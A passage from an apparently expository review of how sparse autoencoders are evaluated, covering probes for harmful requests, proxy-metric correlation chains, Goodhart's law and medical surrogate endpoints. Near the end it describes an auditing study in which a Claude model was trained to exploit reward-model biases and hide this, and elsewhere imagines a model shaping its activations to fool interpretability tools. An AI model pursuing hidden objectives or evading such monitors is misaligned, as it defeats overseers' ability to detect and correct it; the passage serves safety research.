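Smith and colleagues studied one task in more depth: detecting from the activations of Gemma 2 9B's chat version whether a user is asking for something harmful. The correct label depends on the request, not on whether the model refuses it. They trained probes on about 4,000 requests and tested them on about 3,850 from other sources. Both sets included disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that looked suspicious, but the test set used kinds of disguise absent from training.

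A linear probe reached an AUROC of about 0.999 on the new kinds of request. No single latent fit the training data well. Probes using about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of request but did distinctly worse on new ones. Smith and colleagues had predicted that sparse probes would transfer better than dense ones.

They suspected that the SAEs had seen too little chat data, so they trained them further on conversations. This closed only about half of the gap. They also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, which allowed the probes to draw on every latent. The table shows how much AUROC these probes lost compared with a probe on the original activations:

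| SAE | Training data | New requests of familiar kinds | New kinds of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Gemma Scope after further training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss would be hardly noticeable on familiar kinds of request, but on new kinds the AUROC fell from about 0.999 to about 0.95 or 0.96. The probe would therefore rank roughly one in 20 or 25 pairs of positive and negative examples incorrectly, instead of one in 1,000.

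The linear probe performed so well that an SAE probe could at best tie with it. The experiment could therefore show that SAEs do worse on this task, but not that they do meaningfully better. The team would have been encouraged if a substantially different method had come close.

### Google DeepMind's decision

Smith and colleagues announced in March 2025 that they would deprioritise fundamental research on SAEs. They found their own probing results disheartening, but said these alone would not have changed their direction. Other teams had found at about the same time that SAEs also did worse than simpler methods at steering, at making models forget dangerous knowledge, and on the 113 probing tasks. The few successes with clear baselines mostly came from narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in code). The team argued that compelling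 uses should be easier to find if SAEs were a big step forward.

They had also come to doubt that SAEs would find a model's true set of concepts, or that such a set exists. Weak activations often seemed uninterpretable, and absorption left gaps in what latents detected. They thought researchers had invested so heavily in SAEs in the hope that the method would transform the field, which now seemed unlikely to them.

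The team recommended less work on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on the defects that limit SAEs in practice, and cited Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example. They did not call SAEs useless or tell others to stop working on them. Two team members, McDougall and Conmy, helped release the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs later that year.

### Whether a perfect SAE would have won

A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's post imagined an ideal SAE, with a latent for each of the model's features and no reconstruction error. Such an SAE would be extremely valuable for working out how a model computes its outputs, but the commenter thought it might still lose to simple classifiers on the 113 tasks, for three reasons.

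One objection is that Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task, which they chose because the standard methods did best there on average. If the model represents a concept clearly only at another layer, a standard probe can still combine many weakly related features at layer 20, while a sparse SAE probe cannot. A reply to the comment accepted that this favours standard probes somewhat but expected the effect to be small.

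Another possible explanation is that a concept may consist of many features. Suppose a label depends on the sum of 100 independent, equally important features. The sum of any 16 of them has a correlation of only $\sqrt{16/100} = 0.4$ with the full sum, so even a perfect SAE would give a poor 16-latent probe. This explanation is less convincing for the 128-latent probes, which could include all 100 features.

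The third reason is that the model may not represent the concept at all. People chose the labels, and Gemma may have no feature for whether a headline ran on the front page. A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues made a similar point about harmful intent. The model may have a slightly different concept, and an SAE that finds it has worked as intended even if it matches the benchmark's labels less well. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would better test whether SAEs find what the model uses.

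Smith and colleagues had considered this explanation. They noted that if harmful intent is just a vague human category, it is surprising that a linear probe generalizes so well to new kinds of request. And even if SAEs faithfully capture the model's concepts, that does not help someone who needs to detect harmful requests. One concession in the reply to the first commenter was that the results matter little to anyone who only wants SAEs for discovering features.

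In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested something close to a perfect SAE on artificial data. Their argument starts from superposition. Suppose a model stores a million concepts, of which 100 are active at a time. Ignoring constant factors, linear probes need roughly 20,000 dimensions to recover them, while a method that searches for a sparse combination needs about 920. Many language models have a few thousand dimensions, so linear probes could fail where a sparse method succeeds.

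In their data, the label depended on a single feature, and the test set contained combinations of features that never occurred in training. Given the true feature directions, a search for the sparse combination behind each activation gave about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, with up to 10,000 features. With up to 500 features, an older method that learned the directions from data also beat linear probes, by 92% to 83%. So a perfect dictionary can beat linear probes when the label matches one of the features. The experiment did not include labels that match none of them.

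Their results on real activations show much smaller differences. On eight text-classification datasets for Gemma 2 2B, SAE probes averaged 94.6% accuracy, linear probes 95.6% and the older method 95.8%. These test sets contained no new combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark provides them for natural text.

### Tracing a failure back

A failure on a downstream task can come from any earlier step or from a badly chosen task, so by itself it does not show that latents are illegible or that they fail to match the model's features. Finding the cause takes additional experiments, and some of those in these studies come close to identifying it.

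The probes on reconstructions are one example. They could draw on every latent, so their losses must come from the reconstruction itself, not from a restriction to a few latents. The SAE may have discarded information that matters only for unfamiliar requests, or it may have changed the activations so that the probe learned patterns that do not hold for those requests. Either way, a test on familiar requests would have shown almost none of the problem.

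Kantamneni and colleagues traced another failure to a single latent, described as "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". It detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUROC fell to 0.64, about the same as that of a latent described as concerning laboratory equipment. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent for living rooms was most active in English and inactive in French.

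This latent would do well in a legibility test on English text. The mistake is to assume that a latent with a good description tracks the concept the description names. Kantamneni and colleagues also removed latents whose descriptions seemed irrelevant to the task. This raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.02 to 0.05 on two of three tasks, far less than the shift had lowered it, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

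Barin-Pacela and colleagues used artificial data to test the encoder and the dictionary separately. They kept the directions in a trained SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with the slower search. This barely helped, while the same search with the true directions worked almost perfectly. The SAE had learned the wrong directions, as SAEs also did on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

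The comparison of eight SAE designs is the most relevant evidence about the easily computed metrics, because it tests whether designs with better reconstruction also give better probes, regardless of how strong the baselines are. The comparison showed no reliable improvement, although the variation between datasets was large enough to hide a small one. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that probing performance is only a proxy for whether SAEs are useful.

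### Later results with known concepts

Later evidence on unfamiliar data is mixed. In *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, Goodfire found that SAE probes for detecting personal information for Rakuten's AI agents carried over from synthetic training data to real data much better than other probes did. SAE probes lost on this kind of shift in both earlier studies. However, Goodfire sells interpretability tools and tested only one application. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, found that SAE latents also pick up accidental features of the training datasets.

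Smith and colleagues had listed this as one explanation for their result. An SAE can have good latents for punctuation and formatting as well as for violence or deception. If formatting happens to separate the training examples, a sparse probe may use the formatting latents instead of those for violence or deception.

SAEs may also be useful when they are no more accurate. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that SAE-based probes outperformed probes on the original activations when inference compute was limited. In vision, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) used an SAE to constrain how a model changes during fine-tuning, and matched the best existing methods on distribution-shifted images.

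*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) predicted how further training would change a model's performance in different domains. In one experiment, its SAE-based score had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.78 with the actual changes, depending on the SAE's sparsity. Neither probes on the original activations nor probes on the SAE's latents had a meaningful correlation with the changes. The score worked because it first identified which latents the training would shift.

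Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe when researchers can already specify the concept they are looking for. They consider SAEs more compelling when a reusable set of latents helps researchers discover something or compare many questions.

### Looking for unknown concepts

Both 2025 studies found a use for SAEs that they had not set out to test. While looking at the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests, Smith and colleagues noticed one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. They corrected this and other differences in format before training their final probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect result.

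Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text. A latent that fired mainly on punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI's texts more often ended with a full stop. In a well-known grammar dataset, another latent responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that were labelled grammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. But the two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the latent must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled ones.

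Logistic regression could reveal both flaws too. When run over millions of tokens of other text, the classifier for AI-written text responded most to punctuation. Kantamneni and Engels still found SAEs considerably easier to use for this, since the latents already had descriptions. They also suspected that their baseline would miss an accidental pattern that was only the second or third most important, because a classifier combines everything it has learned into a single score.

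Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, generalise from such cases. They distinguish *acting on known concepts*, where the user specifies the concept at the start, from *discovering unknown concepts*, where the aim is to find the concept. Probing and steering belong to the first kind, and *Position* argues that most of the negative results do too. A linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept, so it cannot find concepts nobody has thought of.

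Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses, which Movva helped develop. It takes a set of headlines and the number of readers each attracted, trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selects the latents that best predict readership, and has a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about protests attract more readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, direct prompting and other alternatives, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

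Flawed latents do less harm in suggesting hypotheses than in detection. Once a latent has suggested a concept, a researcher can label the texts for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. If the latent misses half of the headlines about protests, a detector built on it will miss them too, but the direct labels will still include them.

This supports SAEs as tools for exploring data more than as accounts of a model's mechanisms. The hypotheses are about headlines and readers, so they can be correct even if no language model uses the concepts. Peng and colleagues also cite work on mechanisms, in which researchers traced how a language model plans rhymes and adds numbers, and checked their findings by intervening on the model. Peng and colleagues accept that someone who thinks steering and detection are the most important problems need not change their mind about SAEs,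 and that SAEs may still prove useful for known concepts too.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on Google DeepMind's post, described a use that falls between the two categories. Sometimes people know which concept worries them but have no labelled examples that isolate it. For example, if a classifier of professions relies on gender, researchers can delete the latents whose descriptions mention gender, without any data labelled by gender. Marks conceded that deleting words from the text also works well on this example, which makes it weaker evidence for SAEs. Another commenter doubted that this situation would arise often, because people could put the effort spent on interpretability into creating the labelled data instead.

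Checking each hypothesis afterwards removes false discoveries, but it cannot reveal concepts for which the SAE has no latent. A missed concept is a lost opportunity in research on headlines, but when someone is examining a model for dangerous behaviour, it may be the concept that matters. They cannot tell from the list of latents whether a concept is missing.

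## How errors combine when one proxy is judged by another

Most of these experiments compare two neighbouring measures, such as legibility and steering. Anyone who relies on the whole chain needs to know how closely its first measure tracks its last. The first may track the last poorly even when each measure tracks the next one well.

Suppose SAEs vary in how easily people can describe when their latents are active and in how accurate their latents' directions are, and that these two properties are uncorrelated. A legibility score depends only on the first property, success at steering depends only on the second, and an intermediate benchmark depends equally on both. The benchmark then has a correlation of about 0.71 with both legibility and steering success, but those two have zero correlation with each other.

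### The range that two correlations allow

Call the three measures A, B and C. Let $r$ be the correlation of A with B, and $s$ the correlation of B with C. Rescale each measure to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A and C can then each be written as a multiple of B plus an error that is uncorrelated with B:

$$A = rB + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,e_A$$

$$C = sB + \sqrt{1-s^2}\,e_C$$

The errors $e_A$ and $e_C$ also have a standard deviation of 1. For measures on this scale, the correlation is the average of their product. Multiplying the two lines and averaging gives

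$$\text{corr}(A,C) = rs + c\,\sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)}$$

where $c$ is the correlation between the two errors. Since $c$ can be anything from −1 to 1, the correlation of A with C lies between $rs - \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)}$ and $rs + \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)}$. The forum post *When is correlation transitive* gives this proof and shows that both limits are attainable.

With two links of 0.8, $rs$ is 0.64 and the root is 0.36, so the correlation of A with C is between 0.28 and 1. With two links of 0.7, the range is 0.49 ± 0.51, or −0.02 to 1. The correlation is guaranteed to be positive only if $r^2 + s^2$ is greater than 1, so two equal links must each be above about 0.71. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) works out how strong two correlations must be to guarantee a given level for the third. To guarantee 0.5, two equal links must each be at least 0.87.

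Longer chains are easier to picture with angles. Cook (2019), in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive*, derives the same formula from the geometry of a sphere, where a correlation is the cosine of the angle between two directions. A correlation of 0.8 is an angle of about 37°. Two such links can put A and C up to 74° apart, and the cosine of 74° is 0.28. Four links can put the ends of the chain 147° apart, which is a strongly *negative* correlation:

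| Number of links, each 0.8 | Lowest possible correlation between the ends | Correlation if the errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 3 | −0.35 | 0.51 |
| 4 | −0.84 | 0.41 |

Four equal links guarantee a positive correlation only if each is above 0.92.

The last column assumes that the error at each link is unrelated to everything earlier in the chain. Then $c$ is zero and the correlations multiply, so four links of 0.8 give $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. The first measure accounts for only 17% of the variation in the last. If scores are normally distributed, the SAE that scores higher of two on the first measure is also better on the last about 63% of the time, compared with 80% for a single link.

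The product is also a reasonable guess for someone who knows only the two correlations. *When is correlation transitive* proves that it is the average over all arrangements of three measures with those correlations, if every direction is equally likely. But knowing what causes the correlations allows a better estimate. A commenter on the post pointed out that correlation often carries through when B transmits A's influence to C or influences both. It does not carry through when A and C influence B separately, as legibility and steering quality do in the opening example.

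### Picking the highest score

Researchers use proxies to choose between candidates as well as to describe them. Suppose they train 100 SAEs and keep the one with the highest proxy score. If scores are normally distributed, the chosen SAE will on average score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the proxy and the target are jointly normal with correlation $r$, its expected advantage on the target is only $2.5r$ standard deviations, which is 2.0 at a correlation of 0.8 and about 1.0 at 0.41.

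An advantage of 1.0 is still useful, although there is about a 13% chance that the winner is below average on the target. With this chain of proxies, choosing the best of 100 SAEs by the first proxy gives about the same expected advantage as measuring four SAEs perfectly on the target and choosing the best.

A proxy also becomes less informative among the candidates it ranks highest, because their proxy scores are close together while the errors vary about as much as before. If the proxy and the target are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.8 across all candidates falls to 0.48 within the top tenth, and 0.41 falls to 0.18. Comparing similar candidates has a similar effect, which may partly explain why agreement between the metrics in Chanin's audit was 0.44 for very different SAEs but only 0.08 for variants of one design.

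The effect of selecting on a proxy depends on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a proxy that equals the target plus an independent error. When the target and error are both normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and target among the top candidates approaches zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter, so stricter selection continues to help a little. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, this correlation can become negative. The highest scores then come mostly from huge errors, and further selection does harm.

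For such errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of candidates than $\sqrt{1/r^2 - 1}$. That share is about 14% at a correlation of 0.99, about half at 0.9, and 75% at 0.8. At 0.41 the formula gives more than 100%, so any selection could be counterproductive. This is only a rough guide, because nobody has measured how the errors of SAE metrics are distributed. But extreme errors do exist. The SAE that copies the model's coordinates has perfect explained variance, even though it tells us nothing about the model. If one of the 100 candidates is like that and nobody checks L0, it will rank first, however well the metric ranks the other 99.

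Training searches much more thoroughly than picking from 100 finished SAEs does, since gradient descent adjusts millions of weights to lower the loss. Neth discusses a theorem about this kind of full optimisation. If several goods compete for limited resources and the proxy omits some of them, maximising the proxy pushes the omitted ones to their lowest possible level. An SAE's small budget of active latents is roughly such a resource, although the theorem's assumptions fit SAE training only loosely.

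### Errors that two measures share

The same formula shows why agreement between two judges can be misleading. Suppose B is the target, and judges A and C each have a correlation of 0.6 with it. If their errors are independent, the judges correlate with each other at only 0.36. If their errors correlate at 0.8, the judges correlate at 0.87, although each one's correlation with the target is still 0.6.

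Language models from the same family probably share many errors. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce absorption, used GPT-5-mini to judge legibility. GPT-5-mini's scores correlated at 0.74 with people's judgements and, depending on the SAE training method, at 0.81 to 0.94 with GPT-5's scores. If GPT-5 also matched people at 0.74 and the two models' errors were independent, their scores would correlate at only 0.55. The observed correlations would require their errors to correlate at about 0.6 to 0.9.

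That estimate is rough because the two checks may not have compared the same units, and some of the shared "error" could be the human raters' mistakes. Still, the agreement with GPT-5 mainly shows that the results do not depend on which of these two models is the judge. The comparison with people is better evidence that the scores are right.

When two proxies share errors, the link between them looks stronger than it is. This can happen when language models judge both legibility and steering. Two measures can also miss the same problem even if they don't share a judge. Legibility and sparse probing both ignore latents' directions, so SAEs did well on both even when Korznikov and colleagues fixed those directions at random. Good results on both tests are therefore weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

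The scoring procedure is another shared source of error. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that pipeline choices dominate the variation in automated legibility scores. Two studies may therefore agree partly because they use the same pipeline, or disagree about SAEs of equal quality because their pipelines differ.

Sometimes two metrics agree because researchers tuned one to match the other. *CE-Bench* (2025) introduces a legibility metric that needs no judge and subtracts a penalty based on sparsity. The paper sets the size of the penalty to the value that best matched existing benchmark results, and it refers to SAEBench's results as "ground truth". The new metric may be a convenient substitute for SAEBench, but its agreement with SAEBench is weak evidence that either is right.

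### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the target. Each resembles something that happens with SAEs, though none matches exactly.

In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any imperfect proxy. The closest example is Chanin's nearly identical Matryoshka variants, whose one-latent probing scores depended far more on the random start than on the variant. The example fits only loosely because a lucky start might produce an SAE that really is better.

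In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the target no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that misreads wind speeds above its design limit. Similarly, lowering L0 can make latents cleaner until L0 falls below the number of features actually active. In a real model, this boundary may differ from latent to latent.

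*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on the proxy, or on something that links it to the target, and changes the relationship between them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which long answers tend to be good because informative answers are long. Rewarding length then produces longer answers that are no better. Feature absorption is similar, because training gets a sparser description by leaving gaps in a general latent. But absorption also damages the latents directly, whereas in the simplest causal case only the proxy changes.

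*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent that exploits the proxy for its own goals. The nearest case is comparing SAE classifiers with weak baselines, which can make a method look good to readers and reviewers. This is the loosest match, because there is no evidence that anyone chose those baselines to mislead. A real case would be a model that arranged its activations to look harmless to an interpretability tool. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considers adversarial effects unlikely in its own experiments because the models were too weak, but says more capable systems might well produce them.

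The categories overlap, and some people dispute them. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that regressional errors don't resemble what the original law was about. For SAEs, the categories are useful mainly because different kinds of error need different remedies. Repeated training runs reduce the effect of luck on a score, but they don't reduce absorption, which the training objective rewards in every run.

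### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. A trial that waits for patients to die or recover is slow and expensive, so many trials measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, warn that a correlation between the surrogate and patients' health is not enough to justify the substitution.

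Their best-known example concerns irregular heartbeats. People who have them after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so US doctors gave more than 250,000 patients a year encainide or flecainide, drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives in patients whose irregular heartbeats they could suppress. According to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) died within an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they improved the surrogate, irregular heartbeats.

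The Normal Hematocrit Trial shows that even a correlation within a trial can mislead. In the trial, 1,233 patients with severe kidney disease received either a standard or a high dose of a drug that raises hematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells. In both groups, patients with a higher hematocrit were less likely to die. The high dose raised hematocrit, but it also increased the rate of death or heart attack by 30%, partly because it promoted blood clots.

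*Prentice's criterion*, from 1989, states what a surrogate needs beyond correlation. In Fleming and Powers's account, the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole net effect on the outcome. In symbols, with treatment $Z$, surrogate $S$ and outcome $T$:

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

Under one of Prentice's criteria, once you know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment they got should not change your prediction of their outcome. This is hard to verify because it requires knowing about every side effect of the treatment. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for trial protocols, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

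The criterion would require two SAEs with the same legibility score to be equally useful, however researchers produced them. Chanin's SAE with shuffled directions clearly violates this, because it kept its legibility score but became much worse at editing facts.

When a surrogate violates the criterion, a treatment can make the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the outcome. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) calls this the *surrogate paradox*.

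Suppose 10% of patients with irregular heartbeats die, compared with 4% of patients without them. In the placebo group, 50% of patients have irregular heartbeats, so 7% die. A drug cuts that share from 50% to 10%, which alone would lower the death rate to 4.6%. But if the drug also adds 5 percentage points to everyone's risk through a side effect, 9.6% die. Patients without irregular heartbeats still die less often than those with them in both groups. Prentice's criterion fails because, among patients without irregular heartbeats, 4% die on placebo and 9% die on the drug.

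Validating a surrogate properly takes many trials. Fleming and Powers describe the evidence for blood pressure as a surrogate, which came from trials with 500,000 patients in total. For each trial, researchers compared the treatment's effect on blood pressure with its effect on heart attacks, strokes and other events, and they analyzed several classes of drug separately because side effects differ between classes. Blood pressure predicted effects on strokes very well, effects on heart attacks and deaths less well, and effects on heart failure poorly.

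It is risky to assume that a surrogate that works for one class of drug will work for another. Cholesterol had seemed a valid surrogate for judging statins, but a trial of torcetrapib, which works differently, ended early because more patients taking it died even though their cholesterol improved. Similarly, a metric that ranks TopK SAEs correctly may fail for a new SAE design that changes something the metric does not measure, and a metric that predicts how well SAEs do at probing may not predict how well they do at steering.

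Failures do not always generalise either. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors wrongly extended the CAST result from a narrow group of heart-attack patients to people with quite different heart conditions. Likewise, an SAE metric's failure at one layer of Gemma 2 2B is limited evidence about other models.

The parallel with medicine is imperfect. Medical researchers have a clear endpoint in death, which they can eventually count, but interpretability researchers have no agreed way to measure whether someone understands a model well enough to make a safety decision. Medical trials also usually rely on one surrogate instead of a chain. In other ways, SAE researchers have an easier task. They can retrain an SAE with a single change, run every test on every SAE, and build artificial data with known answers, all without risk to patients.

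### Why the published correlations cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the published correlations for each link would give a meaningless result, because some compare latents and others compare whole SAEs. For example, the 0.69 correlation between fuzzing and human intruder scores is across latents, while the 0.70 correlation between sparse probing and the quality of directions in artificial data is across SAEs. A correlation can even change sign between these levels, as the one between legibility and steering mostly did in the 90-SAE study by Wang and colleagues.

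The statistics also differ, since Kendall's tau is not on the same scale as an ordinary correlation. If the scores were normally distributed, Wang and colleagues' tau of 0.298 would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.45.

Noise also lowers measured correlations. If two measures truly correlate at 0.8 but a fifth of the variation in each set of scores is noise, the observed correlation will be about 0.64. Averaging repeated runs would recover part of the difference. Errors shared by both measures raise the observed correlation, so a published figure may be too high or too low.

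Errors can also cancel along a chain. Suppose the first proxy and the final task both depend only on an SAE's true quality, while the benchmark between them adds random noise. The two might then each have a correlation of 0.8 with the benchmark but a correlation of 1 with each other. Multiplying the links would give 0.64 and make the first proxy look much worse than it is. The only way to know how well the first proxy predicts the final task is to compare them directly on the same SAEs.

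No published study seems to score the same SAEs at every link in the chain, from the training objective to a downstream task with strong alternatives. SAEBench comes closest, since its test of unlearning dangerous knowledge resembles a practical task. Chanin's audit left out that test because it requires chat models. The study of 113 classification tasks used some of the SAEs trained for SAEBench, so someone could combine the two sets of results to follow those SAEs further along the chain.

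Studies that cover part of the chain give mixed results:

- *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* compared reconstruction, sparsity and legibility metrics on the same vision SAEs. Only three pairs of metrics had correlations above 0.6 in magnitude. One of these went against the theory, since sparser SAEs tended to have directions that overlapped more.
- *MedSAE* (2025) studied SAEs for a medical image model. Better reconstruction tended to go with latents that were more specific to one class of image, but when L0 became very low, the latents became less specific again.
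- *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested a similar link for *circuits*, small parts of a model that are supposed to carry out a particular task. Researchers usually rate a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the full model's output. With each of three faithfulness metrics, the circuit that scored higher was sometimes worse at reproducing behaviour on held-out tests.

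The whole chain could be tested directly with a modest number of SAEs. If the true correlation between the first proxy and the final task were 0.41, about 45 SAEs would give an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero. Wang and colleagues trained twice that many. The SAEs would have to differ in more than their random seeds, and the final task would need a score precise enough to tell them apart.

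## Tests with a known answer: board games, circuits and models with a planted flaw

Researchers can score a final task precisely only if they know the correct answer. Nobody knows it for an ordinary language model, so researchers have turned to models for which they know at least part of it. SynthSAEBench offers the most certainty, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose every feature, but its activations do not come from a language model. Other tests use more realistic models but offer less certainty.

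### Board games

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) used two language models trained only on game transcripts, one on randomly generated Othello games and the other on 16 million chess games between people. Without being given the rules, the chess model predicted a legal move 99.8% of the time. Earlier work had used probes to read the board from both models' activations, which showed that the models keep track of the position.

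A program can compute the position after every move, so it can label each activation with 768 facts (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares), such as whether there is a white knight on f3. A researcher can then look for the latent that best detects each fact, without anyone having to describe the latent or rate the description. Suppose the knight is on f3 in 100 of the positions tested, and a latent is active in 90 positions, 81 of which have the knight there. Its F1 score is about 0.85.

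However, knowing the position does not reveal how the model stores it. An Othello model might record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white. A latent that tracked this perfectly would be active for black discs on black's turns and white discs on white's turns. Its F1 score as a detector of black discs would be only about 0.5, so the SAE would look poor even though it had found what the model uses.

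Board games also differ from language in how many features are active at once. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that an Othello model's features were far denser than a language model's and became active more often as the board filled up. In some late layers, nearly 128 latents were active per token. The activations had 128 dimensions, so an SAE that merely copied the coordinates would have about the same L0. An SAE design that does well on such data might do poorly on language, where researchers expect few features to be active at a time.

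### Circuits and causal variables

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses ordinary pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, and answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object or grade-school science. Nobody knows how the models do these tasks, but a correct account should predict what happens when a researcher changes part of the computation.

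Researchers change the model's activations using pairs of inputs. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should end with "Mary", but if the second "John" becomes "Mary", it should end with "John". They run the model on both sentences and copy some activations from the second run into the first.

One of the benchmark's two tracks is about finding circuits, which here consist of components and the connections between them. Everything outside the proposed circuit gets its activations from the second sentence. If the circuit contains all that the task needs, the model should still answer "Mary". Mueller and colleagues score this as *faithfulness*:

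$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the model's raw scores for the two answers, $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. Suppose the full model scores "Mary" 4 above "John", the fully replaced model scores "Mary" 4 below "John", and the circuit scores "Mary" 2 above "John". The circuit's faithfulness is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75.

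Faithfulness can exceed 1, because some components push the model towards the wrong answer, and a circuit that leaves them out does better than the full model. This is good if the aim is to find what helps the model do the task, and bad if the aim is to explain everything the model does. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two metrics, each of which covers circuits of many sizes. With $k$ as the share of connections kept, they are

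$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A higher CPR is better, and a CMD of 0 is best. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 at sizes up to half the model and 1.2 above that. Its CPR is 0.85 and its CMD is 0.35. A second method with values of 0.5 and 1 has a CPR of 0.75 and a CMD of 0.25, so the first method scores better on CPR and the second on CMD. In both formulas, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections make up only a tenth of the range of sizes, although a person would have the best chance of understanding them.

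Faithfulness is itself a proxy, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* showed that it can be misleading. Mueller and colleagues included one model whose true circuit they knew, because they had trained it to solve the name task with particular connections. This let them check directly whether a method ranked the true connections above the others.

The best methods for finding circuits were *attribution*, which estimates how much each component affects the answer, and *mask optimisation*, which learns which components to keep.

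The other track is about *causal variables*, the intermediate quantities in a computation. In 12 + 9, one such variable is whether to carry a one. A method has to identify the features of an activation that hold this variable. Researchers then replace those features with their values from a sum that needs no carrying, such as 12 + 5. If the method is right, the model should now answer 11 instead of 21.

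Distributed alignment search, which learns directions from examples of such replacements, did best. SAE latents did no better than the model's own neurons. Distributed alignment search was trained on the variable being tested, an advantage that supervised probes also had in the 113 classification tasks. Neurons had no such advantage, so failing to beat them is a worse result for SAEs than losing to distributed alignment search.

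The correct answer in this track is less certain than a chess position, because a model may not solve a task the way people do. People add by carrying a one, but the small transformer that learned modular addition used a Fourier transform. If a model does not carry, every method that looks for a carry variable will do badly, even if the method is sound. Comparing methods on the same variable partly solves this problem, because if one of them succeeds, the activations must contain something that behaves like the variable.

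### A model with a hidden objective

None of these tasks resembles checking a model for dangerous intentions. Sam Marks and colleagues came closer in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) with an *auditing game*, in which one group trains a flaw into a model and other people who don't know what it is try to find it.

The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers first trained it on fictional documents about a supposed Oxford study of *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models were said to share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of them and to conceal this. To win, auditors had to discover that it behaved oddly because it was doing whatever it believed reward models would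 score highly.

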